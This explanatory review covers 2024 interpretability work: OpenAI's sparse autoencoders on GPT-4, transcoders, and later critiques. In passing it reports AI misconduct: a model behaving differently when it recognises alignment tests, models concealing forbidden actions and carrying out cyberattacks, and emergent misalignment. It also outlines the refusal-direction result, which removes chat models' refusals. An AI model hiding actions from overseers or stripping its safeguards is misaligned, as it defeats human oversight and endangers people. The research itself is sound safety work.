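# Mechanistic interpretability in June 2024: OpenAI's scaled sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the refusal direction

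## What researchers were trying to find inside language models in mid-2024

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it produces its outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts the network's weights (the internal numbers that stay fixed after training) until the network does its task well, rather than setting them by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count people as understanding a network's decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or reach another practical goal, such as controlling it.

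Three papers appeared within two weeks in June 2024. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) broke the internal activity of GPT-4 into 16 million candidate concepts. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced a hard-to-read part of a language model with a more readable substitute. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one internal pattern in each of 13 chat models that controls whether the model refuses a request. All three papers relied on a view of language models that had developed over the previous two years or so.

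### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. A list like this at any point inside the network is called an activation. The model processes the activations through a series of layers, each of which computes something from the current activations and adds the result to them. Researchers call the resulting running total for each token the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

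Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the activation at "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. The second comes from the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes every token separately through a row of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Leaving out details such as normalisation, Arditi and colleagues write the two steps for the token at position *i* as

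$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

Each layer adds its output to a running total, so whatever layer 5 adds is still there at layer 20 unless a later layer cancels it. An experimenter can add to or subtract from this total just as a layer can.

### Concepts as directions

A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers of an activation, and an activation can contain more or less of it. In an example with only two numbers, the activation (3, 4) has a component of 3 along the direction (1, 0), found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results: 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Removing that component leaves (0, 4). Adding 2 units of the direction to the original activation gives (5, 4).

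A direction need not line up with a single entry. The component of (3, 4) along (0.6, 0.8) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and removing it leaves (0, 0), because this activation contained nothing else. For any direction *r* of length one, removal follows the formula

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x).$$

The amount subtracted depends on how much of the direction was there to begin with. Addition puts in the same amount regardless.

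*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect networks to store concepts as directions. The first is an older finding about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language systems assign to words. Taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". The second is a theoretical argument that a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction. A concept stored in a more tangled way would take several layers to recover. The hypothesis concerns only how the network stores a concept, and working out that a passage is sarcastic, for example, may still take many nonlinear steps.

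Researchers can observe a direction by running the model on many texts and noting where the component along it is large, or they can intervene by changing that component and watching the output. Observation alone shows only a correlation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did both with Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from the AI company Anthropic. They found a direction that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. They then set the component to three times its highest recorded value while the model processed correct code, and the model produced an error message for an error that did not exist. When they made the component strongly negative on code with a bug, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

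That is much better evidence that the model uses the direction, but it is limited when researchers set the direction to several times its recorded maximum, because such values do not normally occur. When Templeton and colleagues set a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Interventions of that size show how a direction can affect the output, but not how much it contributes during normal use.

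### Why single neurons fell out of favour

Researchers can look for concepts in single neurons, each of which is a direction along one entry of the MLP layer's activation. Early work on image networks found some neurons with clean meanings, such as curve detectors, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an image-network neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers can tell little about what a model is processing from the fact that a polysemantic neuron has fired.

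The usual explanation in mid-2024 was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. A feature here is a concept or pattern that the model itself represents and uses. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, because when one feature is active, its overlapping neighbours look slightly active too. If each feature is absent from most inputs, two overlapping features are seldom present together, and the network can tolerate the interference.

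Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. They varied how often the features were absent. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and about −0.81 along each of the other two. A ReLU removes the negative readings, but the positive ones remain unless the network filters them out.

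Elhage and colleagues warned at the time that it was unclear how far this carries over to a large language model. Polysemantic neurons also do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues constructed a case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features. Only one feature appears at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore push this neuron to fire for two features, even though the model would not be packing in extra directions.

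Still, superposition was the working assumption of most people who built sparse autoencoders. The April review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) described the same toy model and its premise that concepts vastly outnumber neurons. The theory remains unfinished. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) begins with the example of three colours in a two-dimensional space. Researchers have also begun to reconsider interpreting single neurons.

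### The ordinary sparse autoencoder

If a model does pack its features into overlapping directions, the task is to recover the directions from the activations. Mathematicians had long studied this problem under the name dictionary learning. The tool that interpretability researchers settled on was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network trained to rebuild an activation from a few active units out of very many. Each unit is a latent, a candidate for a feature. (The Anthropic papers call the units "features" outright, which takes for granted the thing one would like to establish.)

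An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes one number *z* for each latent, its activity. The decoder holds one direction per latent and adds these directions up, each multiplied by its activity, to produce a reconstruction. In the version that Gao and colleagues used as their baseline:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

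The *W* terms are tables of learned weights and the *b* terms are learned constants. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the total activity of the latents multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses.

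The activation (3, 4) illustrates the effect of the penalty. Suppose the decoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two together rebuild the activation exactly with activities 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third alone rebuilds it exactly with activity 5, at a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the description with one active latent over the one with two. If (0.6, 0.8) recurs often in the model's activations, devoting a latent to it lowers the SAE's training loss, so the SAE can learn the pattern without anyone supplying a list of concepts in advance.

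The L1 penalty also shrinks latents' activity below the correct value. With λ = 1 and only the third latent in use, the loss is lowest at an activity of 4.5 instead of the correct 5, because the lower activity reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. This shrinkage was one reason Gao and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero.

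### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic published the first of two influential SAE studies on 4 October 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. Most of their analysis concerned an SAE with 4,096 latents. They argued that the typical latent was much easier to interpret than a neuron, and that several latents played a specific causal role and matched no single neuron. They took no position on whether a model is in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also considered more powerful dictionary-learning methods, but worried that these could find patterns that the model itself cannot access.

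Many people doubted that the method would scale from a one-layer model to a commercial product. On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported training SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, though the SAEs had been trained only on text.

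The team also checked whether the SAE's latents simply matched individual neurons. For 82 percent of the latents they sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, explain 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and then predict their activity. On average, its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents.

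The SAEs' reconstructions left out up to about a third of the variance, and no one knew what the missing part contained. In the largest SAE, 65 percent of the latents were dead, meaning that they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens, so most of the extra capacity went unused.

### Three papers in eleven days

OpenAI published its answer, a paper with nine authors, on 6 June 2024. The paper credits the work to the Superalignment Interpretability team, part of a group that OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Both of the group's leaders had left by the time the paper appeared. OpenAI (2024) announced on 14 May that Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, was leaving. Jan Leike posted "I resigned" the same day, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, and wrote on 17 May that the previous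 day had been his last at the company. That week, Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI no longer had a separate superalignment team. Sutskever and Leike are both among the paper's authors, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* on the day of release. Gao and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

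The other two papers are both dated 17 June 2024, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, co-wrote both. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski were fellows of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, when they wrote the transcoder paper with Nanda. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists the paper at an ICML conference workshop in 2024 and then at the main NeurIPS conference that year.

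The refusal work came out of the same programme. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already previewed its main result in a post titled *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, published on 27 April 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post had five authors. Daniel Paleka and Nina Panickssery joined them for the paper, which appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024.

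Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs could grow to the size that a model like GPT-4 seemed to require without most of their latents ceasing to activate during training. They also asked how to tell a good set of latents from a bad one, since accurate reconstruction was not the real goal. Even a perfect SAE describes the model at only one point in its network. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, acknowledged that researchers still had to work out how a model computes its features and what it later does with them.

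Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda worked on the first half of that problem. A latent usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it back to earlier latents through an MLP layer tends to produce either an unmanageably large circuit or an explanation that holds for only one text. They asked whether a wider layer with few active units could replace the MLP layer and separate the connections that hold for every input from those that depend on the text.

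Arditi and colleagues started from one behaviour, refusal. Developers had trained chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users kept finding ways around the training. The researchers wanted to know what changes inside a model when it refuses, and whether removing that one change would be enough to stop it from refusing.

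## Sparse autoencoders at the scale of GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, an open OpenAI model from 2019, and on a series of models that share GPT-4's design, including GPT-4. They took activations from the residual stream late in the network, five sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected many features but less specialisation in predicting the next token. They ran several of their more detailed tests only on GPT-2 small, so the evidence about GPT-4 is more limited than the paper's headline suggests.

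### Keeping only the largest latents

Makhzani and Frey had proposed the TopK rule in 2013. It changes the encoder and removes the penalty from the loss, while the decoder stays as it was:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Suppose five latents have the values 0.9, 0.1, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.7, and k = 2. TopK keeps the two largest values, 0.9 and 1.4, and sets the other three to zero. The decoder then adds 0.9 times the first latent's direction to 1.4 times the third's. Researchers using TopK choose the number of active latents directly, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to try different values of λ until roughly the right number is active.

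TopK also avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Take a single latent whose direction has length one, and let *x* be the amount of that direction really present. An L1 autoencoder picks the activity *z* that minimises

$$(x - z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

The slope of this expression is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. The λ term lowers every active latent by the same λ/2, so weak latents shrink proportionally more. With λ = 1, a latent that should have a value of 1 has a value of only 0.5. Without the λ term, the minimum is at z = x.

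Gao and colleagues checked this on trained SAEs by fixing which latents were active and searching for the activities that gave the best reconstruction. The best activities were higher on average than the encoder's in the L1 models but not in the TopK models. Using these activities closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so TopK must also choose better latents or learn better directions for them.

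### Latents that stop activating

A latent that is never in the top *k* contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training does not adjust it and it stays dead. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of the roughly 2 million latents in a GPT-2 small SAE died.

They used two. At the start of training, they pointed each latent's encoder weights along its own decoder direction, so that every latent began by responding to the pattern it would write. They also gave the dead latents a job. After the live latents have produced their reconstruction, an error *e* = *x* − *x̂* remains. The 512 or so dead latents with the largest values try to rebuild that error, and their failure counts as a small extra loss:

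$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

This trains the dead latents to capture something the SAE currently misses, and it adds about 10 percent to the computation. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens, and only 7 percent of its latents, or more than a million, were dead. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, about two thirds of the latents were dead.

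### How the error falls with size

Gao and colleagues measured normalised error, on which 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, they fitted one formula to the number of latents *n* and the number active per token *k*:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

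The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For k = 32 the formula reduces to approximately

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20.$$

With 131,072 latents the error is about 0.42, and with 16.8 million it is about 0.30. The second number is a prediction, because OpenAI did not have the compute to train its largest SAE to convergence. About 0.20 of the error remains however many latents are added, and making the SAE 128 times as large removes a little over half of the rest. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents. If the formula held that far, which is doubtful, a billion latents would still leave an error of about 0.25. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added.

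The error floor surprised the researchers, since a large enough autoencoder can in principle reconstruct anything. They guessed that some of the activation is noise with no structure to learn. When they trained SAEs on pure random noise, the error fell with an exponent of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations. A component that improves so slowly would look like a floor over any testable range. They also suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure. If the floor is noise, the SAE misses nothing of interest, but the model may well be using whatever structure a sparse sum of directions cannot express. The height of the floor is also uncertain. In the published version by Gao and colleagues, the fit of error against training compute levels off at 0.09.

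### Four measures besides reconstruction

An SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still lose something small that the model relies on. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the model on them. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The older way of scoring the same test gives 98.2 percent. It compares the damage done by the SAE with the damage done by setting the whole activation to zero, and zeroing the residual stream makes the model's predictions far worse. If the normal loss were 2 and zeroing raised it to 12, for example, an SAE could score 98.2 percent while adding 0.18 to the loss. Late in training, reducing the loss by that much takes a great deal of compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that many people outside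 the field did not realise how much performance SAEs lose, and added that studying circuits means inserting several at once, which could reduce performance further. Gao replied that the zero baseline "gives misleadingly big numbers".

The researchers also tested whether the SAE had latents for concepts they expected to find. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment, language and occupation, and measured how well the best single latent did on each. For GPT-4, the scores improved during training, even though the SAE was not trained on the tasks, and they were better than the scores of single entries of the residual stream. The obvious weakness of this test is that people chose the 61 concepts.

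They explained latents from GPT-2 small with an automatic method that takes little compute. It collects texts that activate a latent, cuts each to the shortest ending that still activates it, and replaces tokens that make no difference with wildcards. The resulting patterns predict where the latent will activate. Precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, and recall is the share of actual activations that the patterns predict. Measuring both guards against a flaw in earlier scoring, under which "stop" counted as a good explanation of a latent that responds only to "don't stop" and "can't stop". One sample latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another had 0.06 and 0.05. TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of ReLU latents, with slightly lower precision.

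In the last test, the researchers removed one latent at a time from GPT-2 small and recorded how much the score of every vocabulary token changed, at that position and later ones. To count how many scores a removal affected, they squared the sum of the absolute changes and divided by the sum of the squared changes, which gives exactly *m* when *m* scores change equally and the rest don't change. By this count, removing a latent affected 10–14 percent of the scores, compared with 60 percent for removing an entry of the residual stream. Even so, 10 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens.

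More latents generally helped on all four measures. Increasing the number of active latents, k, made token-pattern explanations worse but improved the probes and narrowed the effects. The trends no longer held at k = 512, which is close to the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 small activation, and many latents were then active much of the time.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged several limitations. Many GPT-4 latents had no single clear meaning when viewed on random examples of their activity instead of the strongest ones. TopK assigns exactly *k* latents to every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. The SAEs were trained with only 64 tokens of context, perhaps too few for GPT-4 to show its most interesting behaviour.

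### Are the latents GPT-4's own features?

The argument that an SAE has found GPT-4's features starts from the assumption that the model's activations are sparse sums of feature directions. The next steps are that an SAE that reconstructs the activations from a few latents must have found those directions, and that the latents' readable meanings and narrow effects confirm it. The floor in the scaling law casts some doubt on the starting assumption, but most of the problems are in the later steps.

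Gao and colleagues gave a counterexample showing that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding meaningful features. An infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 can give every possible activation its own latent, so it reconstructs the activations perfectly but explains nothing about them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the problem also affects finite SAEs, using artificial activations whose features they knew. They built the activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as one would expect in a language model, the SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9 percent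 of the features. TopK, the design used on GPT-4, recovered 43 percent, compared with 99.9 percent when all features were equally common. With unequal frequencies, all four designs found mostly the common features. By analogy, the GPT-4 latents for frequent patterns deserve more trust than the idea that 16 million latents form a complete inventory of the model's features.

A latent's readable meaning is only weak evidence that it reflects something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on models that still had random weights and so had learned nothing. The latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models. A latent can reflect structure in the text itself, whatever the model has learned.

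Korznikov and colleagues later randomised the SAE instead of the model. As baselines, they trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near their random starting values. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 87 percent of the time for the best baseline and 90 percent for ordinary SAEs. The baseline also came close at classifying concepts with few latents (0.69 against 0.72). It matched ordinary SAEs (0.73 against 0.72) on a causal test in which an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

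That baseline is arguably not random, because its decoder directions could move as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. This leaves room for a learned component of 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a component of about 0.02 along each other. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder directions completely, the SAE explained 58 percent of the variance instead of 85 percent in one design, and the causal score fell to around 0.6 in another. Classification performance barely fell. So learned directions matter, but a good score on one of these tests is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right ones. The researchers likewise describe their result as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs.

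The tests themselves have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite. Two of them remove latents and check whether the right concept disappears. Their scores could get worse as an SAE trained for longer, and Chanin recommends dropping both. The most reliable measure was a version of the classification test with 113 datasets instead of the usual five, but even it was poor at separating close variants of the same design. When the interpretability test was repeated on one SAE, the score varied so little that a gap of 0.016 would count as reliable. This suggests that the 0.03 gap between Korznikov's baseline and the ordinary SAEs is more than scoring noise, though it is still a very small gain from learning the directions freely.

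### Where SAEs helped and where they did not

Researchers have also tested whether SAEs are useful, regardless of whether they find true features. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on a few readable latents mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar data than classifiers built on raw activations, contrary to what the team had expected. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model's output towards them, and SAEs did worse than simple alternatives at both. Prompting was the best way to steer. Among the best ways to detect a concept was to use the difference between the average activation on texts with the concept and on texts without it.

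SAEs were more useful when researchers didn't know in advance what to look for. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied why training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. They compared how active the latents were before and after that training and found one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this latent made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the retrained model. A researcher with a dataset of toxic characters could have found a similar direction without an SAE, but would first have needed to suspect that characters were involved.

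Anthropic uses SAEs in a similar exploratory way. Its researchers search transcripts of worrying behaviour for active latents, such as ones for distress or for the suspicion of being tested, which they can use to monitor other transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), this is still unwieldy because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which concern only syntax or particular words. In a preliminary experiment, Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 and answered 95. The strongest ordinary latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-level latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the turn-level latents as a description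 of the turn 77 percent of the time. However, they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74 percent accuracy against 95 percent for the ordinary latents.

### Descriptions in words instead of latents

An SAE describes every activation with the same fixed list of latents, and someone must then work out what each latent means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction. Both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text, because otherwise the descriptions come out as nonsense. The finished systems explained 60–80 percent of the variance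 in the activations.

In pre-release tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another experiment, the model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time.

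The descriptions also contain invented details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. A description can help the second model rebuild the activation without being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other means. In a harder test published in August, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

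### A change of priorities

By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in favour of problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), who announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, regretted having spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, because they could not say what a lower error would let anyone do. They advise choosing a concrete task, trying simple methods first and developing a new one only if those fail. They still rate SAEs highly for discovering the unexpected, but recommend building a dataset to study something already identified.

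One example Nanda and colleagues give is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests but was good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases. SAEs did no better at this than the simpler steering method. Critics replied that important discoveries seldom come from picking a useful task in advance. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true and want some of the field to keep doing open-ended work, but they think curiosity already attracts more than enough researchers to it.

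Anthropic's team moved in the same direction a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December 2026, that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. This is partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude and other systems had also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and Anthropic wanted its interpretability researchers to help find out why.

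## Transcoders and circuits that can be read from weights

An SAE leaves open how the model gets from one activation to the next, and in an MLP layer that step runs through thousands of neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replaced the layer with a transcoder, a wider network that takes the same input and learns to produce the same output with only a few of its units active:

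$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The loss differs from an ordinary SAE's only in its target, which is the layer's output, MLP(x), instead of *x* itself. Each unit, again called a latent, has two fixed vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the latent activates on a given input. The decoder vector, multiplied by that activation, is what the latent adds to the output.

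### Why SAE latents are hard to connect

Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and wants to know which earlier latents produce a later one. An earlier latent's effect passes through many neurons, and each neuron's response depends on the rest of the activation. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(z + c − 2), where *z* is the activity of the earlier latent and *c* is the input from everything else. Raising *z* from 0 to 1 increases the neuron's output by 1 if c = 3, but has no effect if c = −10.

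A researcher can measure the connection between two latents on one text, but the result holds only for that text. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps activate a later latent. The measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later latent stays off in other texts with Polish surnames. Averaging over many texts gives a general figure but hides how much the connection mattered in any one of them.

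### One fixed weight for each pair of latents

Transcoders remove the neurons from the path. A later latent *j* reads the residual stream. With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, and leaving out normalisation, the residual stream at that point is

$$x' = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + \text{(token embedding, attention outputs and constants)},$$

where *z_i* is the activity of an earlier latent and *d_i* its decoder vector. Latent *j* takes the dot product of *x'* with its own encoder vector *e_j*, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the earlier latent's share is

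$$\text{contribution}_{i \to j} = z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The earlier latent's activity depends on the text, but the dot product, which is the weight, is input-invariant, meaning it stays the same whatever the model reads. If the activity is 5 and the weight is 0.3, the earlier latent contributes 1.5. On another text its activity may be 0, so it contributes nothing, but the weight is still 0.3. To answer the question about surnames, a researcher can look up the weight between the English-surname latent and the later one.

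A positive weight doesn't guarantee that the later latent activates. The contributions add up before the ReLU, so a contribution of 1.5 has no effect if everything else adds up to −4.

Information from earlier tokens arrives through attention. Each attention head applies a fixed linear transformation to an earlier token's activation and multiplies the result by an attention score, which determines how much that token contributes. Dunefsky and colleagues could therefore also trace contributions through attention, but they took the scores as given.

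To find a circuit, the researchers start from one latent on one text, compute every contribution to it, keep the largest ones and repeat the process for each latent they kept. They then merge the resulting paths into a graph. They can also replace the decoder vector in the formula with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary. This gives a list, called a de-embedding, of the tokens that most directly activate a latent, without running the model on any text. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

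### What the first transcoders found

The method is useful only if the latents are readable and the transcoder's output stays close to that of the layer it replaces. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small (120 million parameters) and two Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion). They then examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the interpretable latents, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

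The researchers also put each transcoder or SAE into the model and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. At the same sparsity, transcoders did as well as or better than SAEs on all three models. The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage, because the learning rate used for both was tuned on transcoders. That matters little for the main argument, since transcoders need only match SAEs on these measures to be worth using for circuit analysis.

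In a stricter test, the researchers tried to work out what a latent does without reading the text that activates it. In one of several such studies, they picked a latent in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and traced its inputs on a text they could not see. The current token contributed through latents whose de-embeddings were semicolons, the token before it through a latent for years such as 1973 and 1971, the one before that through a latent for surnames, and an earlier one through a latent for an opening bracket. They guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in academic citations. When they then read the texts that activate it, they found passages such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

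Dunefsky and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where it tends to pick a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that neurons in one late MLP layer are important for this. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the *k* transcoder latents whose activity varied most across 100 such prompts, set the rest to zero, and did the same with neurons. A handful of latents recovered most of the original performance, but many more neurons were needed to match it. The latents responded to starting years in a certain range and raised the probability of later years.

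Performance then fell sharply when they added the 24th latent, which raised all the years about equally. They also plotted the results without this latent, but they could identify it as harmful only after seeing its effect on performance. The full transcoder did not match the original layer either. The comparison also depends on how one ranks the neurons, since those whose activity varies most may not matter most for the answer.

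### Anthropic's attribution graphs

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept can appear again and again on its way through the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", on which one path consisted of seven steps, all of them latents for Copenhagen. Their solution at Anthropic was the cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

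$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

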